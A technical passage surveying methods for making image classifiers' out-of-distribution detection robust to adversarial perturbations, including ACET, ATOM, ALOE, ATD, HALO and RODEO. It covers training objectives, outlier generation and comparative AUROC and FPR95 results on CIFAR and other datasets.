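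Perturbing valid and OOD images together is harder to withstand than perturbing either alone. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that it effectively doubles the allowed perturbation. Suppose a valid image scores 0.9, an OOD image scores 0.5, and an attack can move any score by 0.25. Attacking only the valid image lowers its score to 0.65, and attacking only the OOD image raises its score to 0.75, so the valid image still scores higher in both cases. Attacking both leaves the valid image at 0.65 and the OOD image at 0.75, which reverses their order.

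The defences all adapt adversarial training. They differ in which images they perturb and in what quantity they maximise when searching for a harmful perturbation.

### Perturbing only the outliers

Hein and colleagues proposed the earliest of these methods, Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training (ACET), as a remedy for high confidence far from the training data. It minimises

E_valid[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ·E_outlier[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of maxₖ log pₖ(x′ + δ) ]

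The inner search starts from a training outlier x′ and looks for the nearby image on which the network is most confident in any label. Training then lowers that confidence.

The outliers in this first version were noise. Half were training images with shuffled pixels and half were random pixels, and the team blurred them all and stretched their contrast. The search could change each pixel by up to 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255. If the outliers were ordinary photographs, the search might end at an image that deserves one of the labels, and training would then penalize the network for a correct answer. Noise makes this unlikely because almost no such images lie near it.

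Hein and colleagues also trained a network on the same noise without the search, which separates the effect of the outliers from the effect of perturbing them. These are the FPR95 values for CIFAR-10 classifiers, in per cent:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise outliers, no search | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Perturbed noise | 100.0 | 98.3 | 0.8 |
| House numbers | 78.3 | 14.6 | 11.8 |
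| CIFAR-100 photographs | 71.5 | 72.0 | 71.1 |

Without the search, the network learned to reject noise but still accepted nearly all perturbed noise. ACET rejected the perturbed noise too, even though the test used 200 search steps and training used only 40. Neither method helped with CIFAR-100 photographs, which look nothing like noise. ACET also didn't stop confidence from growing as inputs were scaled up, though reaching high confidence took more scaling. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median factor needed to bring random noise to 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

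Later work mostly uses photographs as outliers, with a different loss. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, found the maximum log-confidence hard to optimise and replaced it with the loss from outlier exposure:

E_valid[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ·E_outlier[ max over δ of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′ + δ) ]

ACET adds a search for adversarial perturbations to outlier exposure, but it was still difficult to train. On CIFAR-100, the search seemed to stop working partway through training, and ACET was left out of that comparison.

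### Choosing outliers that are hard to reject

Most pictures scraped from the web are easy to tell from CIFAR-10 photographs, so training on a random selection soon teaches the network little. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, the same group that tested outlier exposure at 1/255, therefore select the outliers before perturbing them. The name stands for Adversarial Training with informative Outlier Mining. The network has an abstention class, and the loss is

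E_valid[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ·E_selected[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of −log p_⊥(x′ + δ) ]

The search looks for the perturbation that lowers the abstention probability most. Each epoch of training has four steps:

1. Draw 400,000 random pictures from Tiny Images and compute p_⊥ for each, without perturbing them.
2. Sort them from the lowest p_⊥ to the highest.
3. Skip a fraction q at the start of the list and keep the next 100,000.
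4. Train on the valid images and the selected outliers, running the search on half of each batch of outliers.

Step 3 skips the hardest pictures because some of them aren't outliers. The makers of CIFAR-10 took its photographs from Tiny Images, so the pool contains many near-duplicates of valid images. ATOM skips 50,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 200,000 for CIFAR-100. When the outliers came from a version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates, skipping none worked best.

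Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show what selection and perturbation each contribute. These are FPR95 values in per cent, averaged over six OOD test sets:

| Training | OOD images unperturbed | OOD images perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7 | 99.9 |
| ACET | 12.3 | 74.5 |
| Selected outliers, no search | 1.9 | 99.9 |
| Random outliers with search | 2.7 | 44.3 |
| Selected outliers with search (ATOM) | 1.7 | 20.6 |

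Selection alone gave no protection, but combining it with the search halved the error rate. The effect was similar on CIFAR-100, where the FPR95 on perturbed images fell from 70.3% to 38.7%.

Some of the protection extended to types of image corruption not used in training. The test used 75 versions of each OOD image, with blur, noise and other common defects, and kept the one with the lowest abstention probability. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, ATOM accepted 25.3% of these images, compared with 56.3% for outlier exposure. But with CIFAR-100, ATOM accepted 93.2%.

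Chen and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that selecting outliers reduces the amount of valid training data needed. Valid inputs form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The pool of outliers contains a few points on a shell just outside the cloud, many points far away and some stray valid inputs. The far points don't help, because even a detector with a badly placed boundary rejects them. If training keeps only outliers near the current boundary, the number of valid examples it needs falls from about d/γ² to about d/γ⁴, where γ measures the gap between valid and OOD inputs. However, unless the outliers cover the shell evenly, the number of outliers that the theorem requires grows exponentially with γ⁴.

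ATOM never perturbs valid images during training, which leaves it vulnerable to attacks on them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Its AUROC was 98.3% on unperturbed images but 15.6% when they perturbed only the valid ones. A network with this weakness rarely accepts an out-of-distribution image, but an attacker can easily make it abstain on a valid one.

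### Perturbing valid images as well

ALOE, short for Adversarial Learning with inliner and Outlier Exposure, runs a search on both sets. It is the method that Chen and colleagues proposed after breaking outlier exposure at 1/255. They minimise

E_valid[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of −log p_y(x + δ) ] + λ·E_outlier[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′ + δ) ]

The first term is ordinary adversarial training, and the second is ACET with the uniform target. The authors also trained networks with parts of this loss. The table gives AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10, averaged over six test sets, with both sets perturbed by up to 1/255 in the last column:

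| Training | Unperturbed | Both sets perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.5 | 25.1 |
| Perturbed valid images, no outliers | 87.2 | 66.7 |
| Perturbed valid images, unperturbed outliers | 97.8 | 78.4 |
| Both perturbed (ALOE) | 98.3 | 91.3 |

Every part of ALOE's loss helped, and its performance on unperturbed images barely dropped. However, the perturbations were tiny, and at 4/255 its AUROC fell to 75.5%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained and tested ALOE at 8/255, using softmax confidence as the score. Its AUROC was 84.3% on unperturbed images and 28.7% when both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were perturbed.

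One weakness is that the search on valid images raises the label loss, whereas an ID→OOD attacker tries to flatten the output. With ten labels, a uniform output has a loss of log 10 = 2.3, while an output with 0.99 on one wrong label and the rest spread evenly has a loss of 6.8. The search therefore tends to find confident mistakes. Training on them can still protect against flat outputs, because the network's confidence is never lower than p_y, the probability it gives the correct label. If the worst perturbation within the limit leaves the loss at 0.1, the confidence stays at or above 0.90 for every perturbation within the limit. This guarantee doesn't hold for images where an attacker can change the predicted label.

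The authors also bound the error on OOD inputs that differ from the training outliers:

error on new inputs ≤ best achievable error + training error + ½·divergence

All three errors are worst-case errors under perturbation. The divergence is the largest amount by which the gap in error between any two detectors can grow when the test outliers replace the training outliers. If it is small, a detector that has lower error than the others on the training outliers will also do well on the test outliers. Nobody can compute the divergence without the test outliers, so the theorem explains when training outliers help but gives no error rate for a real classifier.

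Augustin and colleagues independently arrived at the same objective and called it RATIO. They limited the l2 norm of the perturbation instead, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. During training, the limit was 0.25 or 0.5 for valid images and 1 for outliers.

The RATIO paper tested OOD detection by perturbing only the OOD images, by up to 1. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 8.7% for outlier exposure, 81.9% for ACET and 84.3% for RATIO trained with the smaller perturbation limit on valid images. RATIO was also easier to train than ACET. When valid images were perturbed by up to 0.5, perturbing the outliers during training raised label accuracy from 70.4% with ordinary adversarial training to 73.3% with RATIO. The paper suggests that the outliers act as additional training images, since both terms of the training loss teach the network to keep its output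 constant around each image.

### A separate detector on robust features

ALOE and RATIO use one network for labels and abstention. Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead train a separate detector, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD). It has three parts:

- φ is a classifier that already went through adversarial training, with its last layer removed. It turns an image into a list of features and doesn't change further.
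- D takes the features and returns the probability that the image is valid.
- G turns random numbers z into artificial features and learns to make D accept them.

D and G train against each other on

min over G, max over D of E_valid[ min over δ of log D(φ(x + δ)) ] + α·E_outlier[ min over δ of log(1 − D(φ(x′ + δ))) ] + (1 − α)·E_z[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

The discriminator D is trained to score perturbed valid images high, and to score perturbed real outliers and artificial features from the generator G low. Setting α to 0.5 gives the real outliers and the artificial features equal weight. G is meant to cover kinds of OOD input that the real outliers lack. It produces features rather than images because features have fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate.

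ATD does not perturb the artificial features. The paper argues that this is unnecessary because the generator G already produces them to fool the discriminator D, and in its tests perturbing them lowered the AUROC. A two-dimensional example suggested one reason for the drop, which is that G keeps producing new points, so the target of the perturbation search keeps changing. In the same example, perturbing the valid points widened the accepted region, while perturbing the outliers narrowed it. Robustness on valid inputs competes with robustness on outliers wherever valid inputs and outliers lie close together.

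The CIFAR-10 experiments used photographs of food as the real outliers and tested on eight OOD sets. When both the in-distribution and OOD test images were perturbed by up to 8/255, ATD had an AUROC of 69.3%. The best earlier defence reached 41.5%, although the attack on it used only 10 search steps, compared with 100 for ATD. Robust features contributed most to ATD's result. Its AUROC under this attack fell to 2.9% with features from an ordinary classifier, and to 51.1% with robust features but no perturbations while training D.

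### Separating correct outputs from stable ones

ALOE trains only on perturbed images, so a single term has to produce both the right output and a stable one. HALO (Helper-based AdversariaL OOD detection) gives each aim its own term. It builds on TRADES, a 2019 method for adversarial training that does the same for labels:

−log p_y(x) + β·max over δ of KL( p(x), p(x + δ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when two outputs are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term rewards predicting the correct label for the unperturbed image, the second penalises the largest change in the output that a perturbation can cause, and the weight β sets the balance between them.

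Lyons Keenan and colleagues apply this idea to both sets:

L_valid = −log p_y(x) + β·max over δ of KL( p(x), p(x + δ) ) + γ·( −log p_ỹ(x̃) )

L_outlier = KL( p(x′), uniform ) + β·max over δ of KL( p(x′), p(x′ + δ) )

L = E[ L_valid ] + η·E[ L_outlier ]

The output's divergence from the uniform distribution equals log K minus the output's entropy, so lowering this divergence on outliers raises their entropy. At test time, the classifier abstains when an entropy-based score is high.

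Once the unperturbed outputs have reached their targets, HALO's two stability terms nearly match ALOE's losses. If p(x) puts all its probability on the label y, then KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) is −log p_y(x + δ). If p(x′) is uniform, then KL(p(x′), p(x′ + δ)) is the outlier-exposure loss at x′ + δ minus its minimum, log K. Like ALOE, HALO therefore tends to find confident mistakes when it perturbs valid images. It differs from ALOE mainly in having separate terms for unperturbed images.

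HALO also has a "helper" term, which comes from the method that produced ATD's robust features. Suppose an ordinary classifier labels x "cat" and x + δ "dog". The helper image x̃ is then x + 2δ, and its label ỹ is "dog". HALO trains the network to output "cat" for perturbations up to the limit ε but allows the output to change beyond it. Adversarial training tends to push the boundary between labels further out than necessary, which lowers accuracy, and the helper term counteracts this.

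One training step looks like this, with the authors' default settings:

```
input: 128 valid images x with labels y, 128 outliers x'
       classifier p, ordinary classifier h trained beforehand

function search(x):
    δ ← small random values
    repeat 10 times:
        δ ← δ + (2/255) · sign( gradient of KL(p(x), p(x+δ)) in δ )
        clip δ to ±8/255 and x+δ to the valid pixel range
    return δ

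for each valid image x with label y:
    δ ← search(x)
    ỹ ← most probable label in h(x+δ)
    L_valid ← −log p_y(x) + 3·KL(p(x), p(x+δ)) − 0.5·log p_ỹ(x+2δ)

for each outlier x':
    δ ← search(x')
    L_outlier ← KL(p(x'), uniform) + 3·KL(p(x'), p(x'+δ))

L ← mean(L_valid) + 2·mean(L_outlier)
change the weights of p one step in the direction that lowers L
```

The search has to start at a random point because KL reaches its minimum of zero at δ = 0, where its gradient is also zero. Ten search steps per image make training much slower, but a full 50-epoch run took only about an hour and a quarter on one Nvidia H100.

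The authors compared versions of the method, at settings that gave similar label accuracy under attack, to find out which terms matter. They averaged AUROC over six test sets, with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs perturbed. TRADES alone, without outliers, reached 46.3%. Adding the two outlier terms raised this to 58.8%, and adding the helper term raised it to 60.4%. Adding a second helper term, for outliers, lowered it to 51.1%. The authors suspect that this last term narrows the protected region around the training outliers, which is harmful because the test outliers come from elsewhere.

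### How the methods compare under the same attack

Published results are hard to compare because each team chose its own outliers, test sets and perturbation sizes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for every method in their main comparison. The training outliers came from TIN597, a set of photographs that doesn't overlap with the test images. The six out-of-distribution test sets were CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, house numbers, textures, scenes from Places365 and MNIST digits. The attack took 40 steps, changed each pixel by up to 8/255 and targeted the score each method uses to decide whether to abstain.

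Averaged over the six test sets, the AUROC values in per cent are:

| Perturbed images | Outlier exposure | ATOM | TRADES | ALOE | ATD | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 96.7 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 88.0 | 91.1 |
| Valid only (ID→OOD) | 3.0 | 9.5 | 57.6 | 53.1 | 66.1 | 77.8 |
| OOD only (OOD→ID) | 1.0 | 64.6 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 72.3 | 79.6 |
| Both | 0.0 | 0.5 | 46.1 | 35.9 | 48.9 | 61.8 |

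HALO has the best average under every attack. Outlier exposure and ATOM do better without an attack, so they are better choices for anyone who expects no attacker. ALOE trains on outliers and perturbs both the in-distribution and outlier training inputs, yet under attack it does worse than TRADES, which trains without outliers. How a method balances correct and stable outputs can therefore matter more than whether it uses outliers.

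When the attacker perturbs both sets, the averages hide large differences between test sets:

| OOD test set | ATOM | TRADES | ALOE | ATD | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 44.45 | 31.93 | 34.95 | 48.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.06 | 49.21 | 35.76 | 40.64 | 57.39 |
| House numbers | 0.03 | 51.83 | 35.06 | 37.57 | 61.92 |
| Textures | 0.58 | 48.10 | 35.60 | 46.03 | 70.62 |
| Places365 scenes | 0.04 | 49.23 | 35.90 | 38.82 | 55.02 |
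| MNIST digits | 2.38 | 33.55 | 41.36 | 95.46 | 77.10 |

When both the valid and the out-of-distribution images are perturbed, HALO leads on five of the six out-of-distribution sets, but its AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 48.85%, slightly worse than guessing. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the perturbed valid images, it also accepts 84% of the perturbed CIFAR-100 photographs and 63% of the perturbed house numbers. HALO does much better when only the valid images or only the out-of-distribution images are perturbed. In either case, its AUROC is about 67% on CIFAR-100 and 81% or 82% on house numbers. The HALO paper describes an attacker who perturbs both as a more speculative threat.

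There is no sign that the defence merely hid useful gradients from the attack. Perturbations made on a different network and a search that uses no gradients both did less damage than the main attack.

### Why ATD does so well on digits

On MNIST, ATD far outperforms HALO under the combined attack, with an AUROC of 95.46% against 77.10%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that unstable training between the generator and discriminator caused the detector to overfit to this simple dataset. They didn't test this explanation, and their other results fit it poorly. MNIST wasn't part of ATD's training data, and ATD reached 95.92% when they retrained it with more data. A result caused by one unstable run would be unlikely to repeat so closely. ATD may have a real advantage on images that look very unlike photographs, although a single test set of digits isn't enough to confirm this.

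The retraining also helps explain why ATD's own paper reports a much better result, 69.3% with both sets perturbed. There, ATD took its features from a classifier trained on 500,000 additional images from Tiny Images that another classifier had labeled. Lyons Keenan and colleagues left these images out of the main comparison so that all methods would have the same data. They also used different outliers and test sets.

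With the additional images and longer training for both methods, the average AUROC under the combined attack was 59.1% for ATD and 60.8% for HALO. ATD's average is this close only because of its high score on MNIST, which hardly changed. On the other five test sets, the additional images raised ATD's average from 39.6% to 51.8%, while HALO's went from 58.8% to 59.1%. HALO's lead therefore depends heavily on the amount of training data and on which test sets are averaged.

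### Does robustness in one direction give the other?

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a network needs training on both kinds of attack. They illustrate this with points in a plane. Two squares, each three units wide, contain the two valid classes, and two more squares contain the outliers. An attacker can move any point by up to 1.5 units along each axis. The squares are far enough apart that a network could classify every perturbed valid point correctly and abstain on every perturbed outlier.

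They trained a small network in four ways:

| Training | Withstands attacks on valid points | Withstands attacks on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | no | no |
| With a stability term for valid points | yes | no |
| With a stability term for outliers | no | yes |
| With both stability terms | yes | yes |

Robustness on valid points did not carry over to outliers, or vice versa. When training perturbed only the valid points, the network classified the whole region around them correctly, but an attacker could still move some outliers to places where the network answered instead of abstaining.

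The results on photographs are less clear-cut. ATOM, which perturbs only outliers in training, fits the pattern, with an average AUROC of 64.6% when the attacker perturbs OOD images but 9.5% when the attacker perturbs valid ones. TRADES is an exception because it perturbs only valid images in training, yet it reaches 60.5% when the attacker perturbs OOD images, compared with 1.0% for outlier exposure. On house numbers, TRADES reaches 67.3% and outlier exposure 0.0%.

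Augustin and colleagues also found some transfer. When they perturbed the OOD images, a network trained adversarially on valid images, without outliers, had an AUROC of 57.4%, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary network. In the other direction, ACET, which perturbs only outliers during training, classified 52.3% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, while outlier exposure classified none. That test measures classification accuracy rather than abstention, so it is only indirect evidence about ID→OOD attacks.

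The example in the plane probably exaggerates the separation. A small network can learn about one square without changing its output near another, but photographs of cats and of house numbers share edges, colours and textures, so a network that is stable around one kind may be fairly stable around the other. This transfer is only partial, since adding the outlier terms to TRADES improved AUROC under the combined attack by more than 12 points in the comparison of HALO's terms.

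### Harder valid images

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and the methods do much worse when the valid images are more varied. Lyons Keenan and colleagues repeated the comparison with CIFAR-100 as the valid set. When they perturbed both the valid and the OOD images, no method reached an AUROC of 50%, the score expected from abstaining at random, on any of the five OOD test sets. HALO's results ranged from 24% to 34%, and TRADES did better than HALO on four of the sets.

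The number of classes explains only a little of this. HALO trained on the first 25 classes of CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 30.7% on CIFAR-10 photographs under the combined attack, compared with 24.1% when trained on all 100 classes. The authors suspect that the size or variety of the dataset matters more.

HALO also did poorly under smaller perturbations. With Tiny ImageNet as the valid set and a limit of 2/255, its AUROC under the combined attack was between 33% and 44%. On four of the five test sets it scored lower than OSAD, an earlier method that adds denoising layers to the network and trains without outliers.

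Traffic signs were far easier. HALO, trained on German traffic signs and tested with textures as the OOD inputs, had an AUROC of 94.3% when both sets were perturbed by up to 8/255, compared with 81.0% for ATD. Signs have standard shapes and colours, and textures look very different. A good result on one pair of datasets is therefore a poor guide to results on another, particularly one whose OOD images resemble the valid ones.

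Large models pretrained on images and text might supply some of the variety that these training sets lack. CLIPN uses such a model to detect unperturbed OOD images, and RODEO uses one to add to the outliers used in adversarial training. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention both methods but do not include them in their comparison.

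## Where do training outliers come from when no one has collected the right ones?

An adversarial search explores only inputs near its starting outlier, so poorly chosen outliers can leave most of the input space uncovered. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give uniform outputs on images of house numbers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it rejected 99.8% of house numbers, up from 13.7% with ordinary training. But it rejected only 9.9% of Tiny ImageNet photographs, down from 13.6%.

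Robust methods have the same weakness. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, retrained ALOE and ATD with digits, house numbers or noise as outliers instead of Tiny ImageNet. Both methods became much worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack.

The paper explains this with a simple model, which is easy to work through in one dimension. Valid inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the OOD inputs met in use follow the same curve centred on 4. The best boundary between valid inputs and training outliers lies halfway between their centres:

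| Centre of training outliers | Boundary | Valid inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted if an attacker can move them by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.003% | 50% | 69.1% |

Outliers that are too close to the valid data teach the classifier to abstain on valid inputs, while those too far away leave a gap where it still accepts OOD inputs. Training outliers also need to surround the valid data, because all three boundaries would accept nearly all of the OOD inputs if they were centred on −4.

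ATOM selects hard outliers from a large pool and ATD adds artificial features, but both need real outliers. Other methods try to make suitable outliers from the valid data.

### Searching around each class

Yu, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Open-Category Classification by Adversarial Sample Generation*, generate outliers one at a time. For each label, they look for the point x that minimises

D(x) + λ₁·max(0, d_valid(x) − C₁) + λ₂·max(0, C₂ − d_made(x))

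The discriminator D is a classifier that separates valid points from generated ones, and D(x) is its estimated probability that x is valid. The method adds x to the generated points and retrains D before computing D(x). The second term penalises points further than C₁ from the nearest valid example, and the third penalises points closer than C₂ to an earlier generated one. Good outliers are therefore distinguishable from the valid data, close to it, and spread out around it.

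Suppose both limits are 1 and both weights are 0.1. A candidate 1.5 units from the nearest valid point and 0.4 from an earlier outlier is 0.5 too far from the first and 0.6 too close to the second, so its penalty is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.11. The search generates 200 outliers per label. The method then trains one detector per label and abstains when every detector rejects the input.

The paper used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that is quick to retrain. In one test, the known labels were the digits 2, 3 and 5, with 100 training images each. The method recognised 91.1% of the other digits as unfamiliar, compared with 81.8% for ordinary support vector machines that abstain when no label scores above zero. But it correctly labelled only 60.5% of the known digits, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary machines. With 1,000 images per digit, the loss on known digits shrank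 to about two percentage points and the gain on unfamiliar ones shrank to about one. Retraining a discriminator for every candidate would also be very slow with a large neural network.

*Ambiguity Detection*, an AI alignment proposal that cites this work, would train without outliers. It would penalize a classifier for the share of the input space it assigns to known labels. Nobody can measure that share directly for images, so the proposal suggests using adversarially generated points to trace the boundary, but it reports no experiments.

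### Training a generator to find the boundary

Lee and colleagues replaced the point-by-point search with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator G and a discriminator D train against each other, as in ATD. Here G produces whole images instead of features. Their version trains G and D on

min over G, max over D of β·E_G[ KL(uniform, p(x)) ] + E_valid[ log D(x) ] + E_G[ log(1 − D(x)) ]

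The last two terms are the usual GAN objective, which pulls the generated images towards the valid data. The first term pulls them towards images for which the classifier p gives nearly uniform outputs. Together, the terms favour images at the edge of the valid data. Training alternates between updating D, updating G, and updating the classifier to label valid images correctly and give uniform outputs on generated ones.

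ACET searches for images on which the classifier is too confident, whereas Lee and colleagues' generator searches for images on which the classifier is already unsure. The classifier and generator therefore both reduce the same loss term, and only the discriminator, D, pushes the generator towards more difficult images.

With the generator, the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 39.1% of scene photographs, compared with 14.0% after ordinary training. The method did less well in later tests. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *VOS* that it lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 51.1% to 37.3% with one network design, but raised it from 48.7% to 83.7% with another. The generator can also produce valid images. When Lee and colleagues trained it on MNIST, some outputs looked like new digits.

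### Sampling unlikely features

Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) generates outliers as features instead of images. Features are the list of numbers that a network computes just before its last layer. VOS fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with a separate mean for each and a shared covariance. It then draws 10,000 points from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as an outlier.

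Suppose the network describes each image by a single number. Two cats have the features 1 and 3, and two dogs have 9 and 11. The means are 2 and 10, and the shared variance is 1. The density of the cat class is

exp(−(v − 2)²/2) / √(2π)

which is 0.40 at v = 2, 0.054 at v = 4 and 0.00013 at v = 6. The least likely of 10,000 draws typically lies about four standard deviations from the mean. VOS would therefore pick an outlier near −2 or 6 for cats and near 6 or 14 for dogs. Over many training steps, these points cover both the gap between the classes and the space outside them.

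The classifier learns to separate valid features from outliers by their energy, E(v) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit of label k. The added loss is

E_outlier[ −log σ(φ(E)) ] + E_valid[ −log σ(−φ(E)) ]

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and φ is a small network that turns the energy into an abstention score. In the example, if the logits are 6 − v for cats and v − 6 for dogs, the energy is about −4 at both class means, −0.7 at v = 6, and −8 at v = −2 and v = 14. No single energy cut-off separates the valid features from the outliers, but φ can learn to give low scores near −4 and high scores on either side.

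Du and colleagues tested VOS on an object detector, which finds and labels the objects in a photograph. VOS reached an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for GAN images and 90.2% for outlier exposure with real photographs. Random Gaussian features that weren't fitted to the classes reached 86.0%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on placing the outliers carefully. Treating the outliers as an abstention class instead of using the energy loss lowered AUROC to 85.3%.

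The results for image classification are disputed. Du and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 24.9% for VOS on CIFAR-10, compared with 33.0% for the energy score without outliers. In *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a similar network and the same six kinds of test image. They measured a similar 33.4% for the energy score, but 43.1% for VOS. A Gaussian may also describe the features poorly when there are many classes.

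### Blending valid images with outliers

A bird classifier is more likely to meet an unknown species of bird than a picture of a car, and ordinary outliers help little with that. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, built tests for this problem by holding out some of the classes in collections of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. Their method, MixOE, blends a valid image x with an outlier x′ and blends the training targets in the same proportion:

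x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′

ỹ = λ·(correct label) + (1 − λ)·(uniform output)

Training draws λ at random between 0 and 1. With 200 labels and λ = 0.6, the target confidence is 0.6 + 0.4/200 = 0.602. Another version pastes a patch of one image into the other instead of averaging pixels. The table gives its FPR95 on the held-out classes, averaged over three ways of choosing them:

| Valid images | Plain confidence | Outlier exposure | MixOE with patches |
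|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.6 | 79.9 | 70.5 |
| Cars | 43.9 | 47.5 | 31.1 |
| Butterflies | 67.2 | 69.0 | 59.8 |
| Birds | 77.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 |

On all four collections, outlier exposure made detection slightly worse and MixOE improved it. MixOE also raised label accuracy by 1.1 points on average, perhaps because blends close to valid images act as extra training data. But MixOE still accepted nearly three-quarters of the unknown birds.

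The graded target also limits the damage from blends that are practically valid, because an image with λ = 0.95 keeps almost all of its label. When Du and colleagues blended pairs of valid objects and trained towards a uniform output regardless of the proportions, AUROC was only 61% to 64%, and the detector became worse at finding familiar objects.

### When the generated outlier is valid

Zheng and colleagues measured the harm from mislabelled outliers by mixing CIFAR-100 images into the real outliers used to train a CIFAR-100 classifier. As the share of CIFAR-100 images in the mix rose from 0% to 75%, FPR95 rose from 35.7% to 64.2%.

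If a classifier with an abstention class is trained on equal numbers of valid images and outliers, and a share m of the outliers is a fair sample of valid images, the ideal abstention probability for a clearly valid input is m/(1 + m). At m = 0.75, that is 43%. The ranking of inputs wouldn't change, because all valid inputs are affected equally. But a real network has limited data, and at 75% contamination only a quarter of its outliers are useful. A generator may also do more damage than random contamination if its mistakes cluster. If it keeps drawing horses, for example, the classifier would learn to abstain on horses in particular.

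Zheng and colleagues' method, ATOL, accepts that some generated images will look valid and builds an artificial task around them:

1. Choose one centre for each label among the generator's input codes. Images generated from codes near a centre get that label, and images from codes far from every centre serve as outliers.
2. Make the generator preserve distances, so that codes far apart produce images far apart.
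3. Train the classifier on real images as usual, and on the generated images with their assigned labels or a uniform target.
4. Align the internal features of real and generated images that share a label.

If the alignment works, the classifier treats the generated "valid" images like real ones, and learning to reject the generated outliers helps it reject real outliers too. A generated outlier may look like a horse to a person, as long as its features differ from those of real horses. ATOL's FPR95 was 14.3% on CIFAR-10 and 55.1% on CIFAR-100. With a stronger image generator, it fell to 8.6% and 36.7%, respectively.

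### RODEO: turning valid images into outliers

RODEO uses pretrained models to decide what an outlier should show and then to draw it. One of these is CLIP, which converts images and texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the image. Another is a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. The full procedure is:

1. **Find related words.** For each valid label, take the 1,000 nearest words in a language model called Word2Vec. For "screw", one of them might be "nail".
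2. **Remove words that are too similar.** Discard a word if its CLIP representation is closer to a valid label than two ImageNet labels are on average. Add descriptions of damage, such as "a photo of a broken screw".
3. **Add noise to a valid image.** The amount is random, up to 60% of the way to pure noise. Less noise preserves more of the original.
4. **Remove the noise under guidance.** At each step, the gradient of the CLIP similarity pushes the image towards the chosen description. This uses a version of CLIP trained on noisy images.
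5. **Remove images that still look valid.** Discard an image if its CLIP similarity to the original label exceeds the average similarity between ImageNet images and wrong labels.
6. **Train adversarially.** Give the remaining images the abstention label K+1, and train on valid images and outliers after a 10-step PGD attack on each.

Starting from a valid image keeps each outlier close to the valid data, and varying the descriptions and noise levels makes the outliers diverse. The filter in step 5 is strict because its threshold is an average over mismatched pairs, so many images that clearly don't show the original label will also exceed it.

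Mirzaei and colleagues tested RODEO mainly on one-class problems. Each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was used in turn as the only valid class, with the other nine as OOD. The average AUROC was 87.4% on unperturbed images and 70.2% under a 1,000-step PGD attack that perturbed both valid and OOD images by up to 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, it was 69.3%, although the team had to leave out the attacks that require at least three outputs. Results under PGD ranged from 55.2% with cats as the valid class to 81.4% with cars. The generated outliers don't provide robustness by themselves. Without adversarial training, they gave an AUROC of 93.1% on unperturbed images and 0.0% under attack.

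### Are generated outliers better than collected ones?

The paper also kept RODEO's training procedure and replaced only the outliers. In the table, each cell gives the AUROC without an attack and under the 1,000-step attack, and the average covers six datasets:

| Source of outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CT scans of heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4 / 15.2 | 60.1 / 11.6 | 59.0 / 0.5 | 54.8 / 7.1 |
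| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 / 69.3 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 76.6 / 36.5 |
| Valid images blended with ImageNet | 59.4 / 30.8 | 59.6 / 1.7 | 54.4 / 20.6 | 62.6 / 25.3 |
| Dream-OOD (diffusion model) | 58.2 / 24.7 | 80.5 / 51.4 | 69.9 / 1.2 | 62.4 / 22.7 |
| RODEO | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 | 85.1 / 65.6 |

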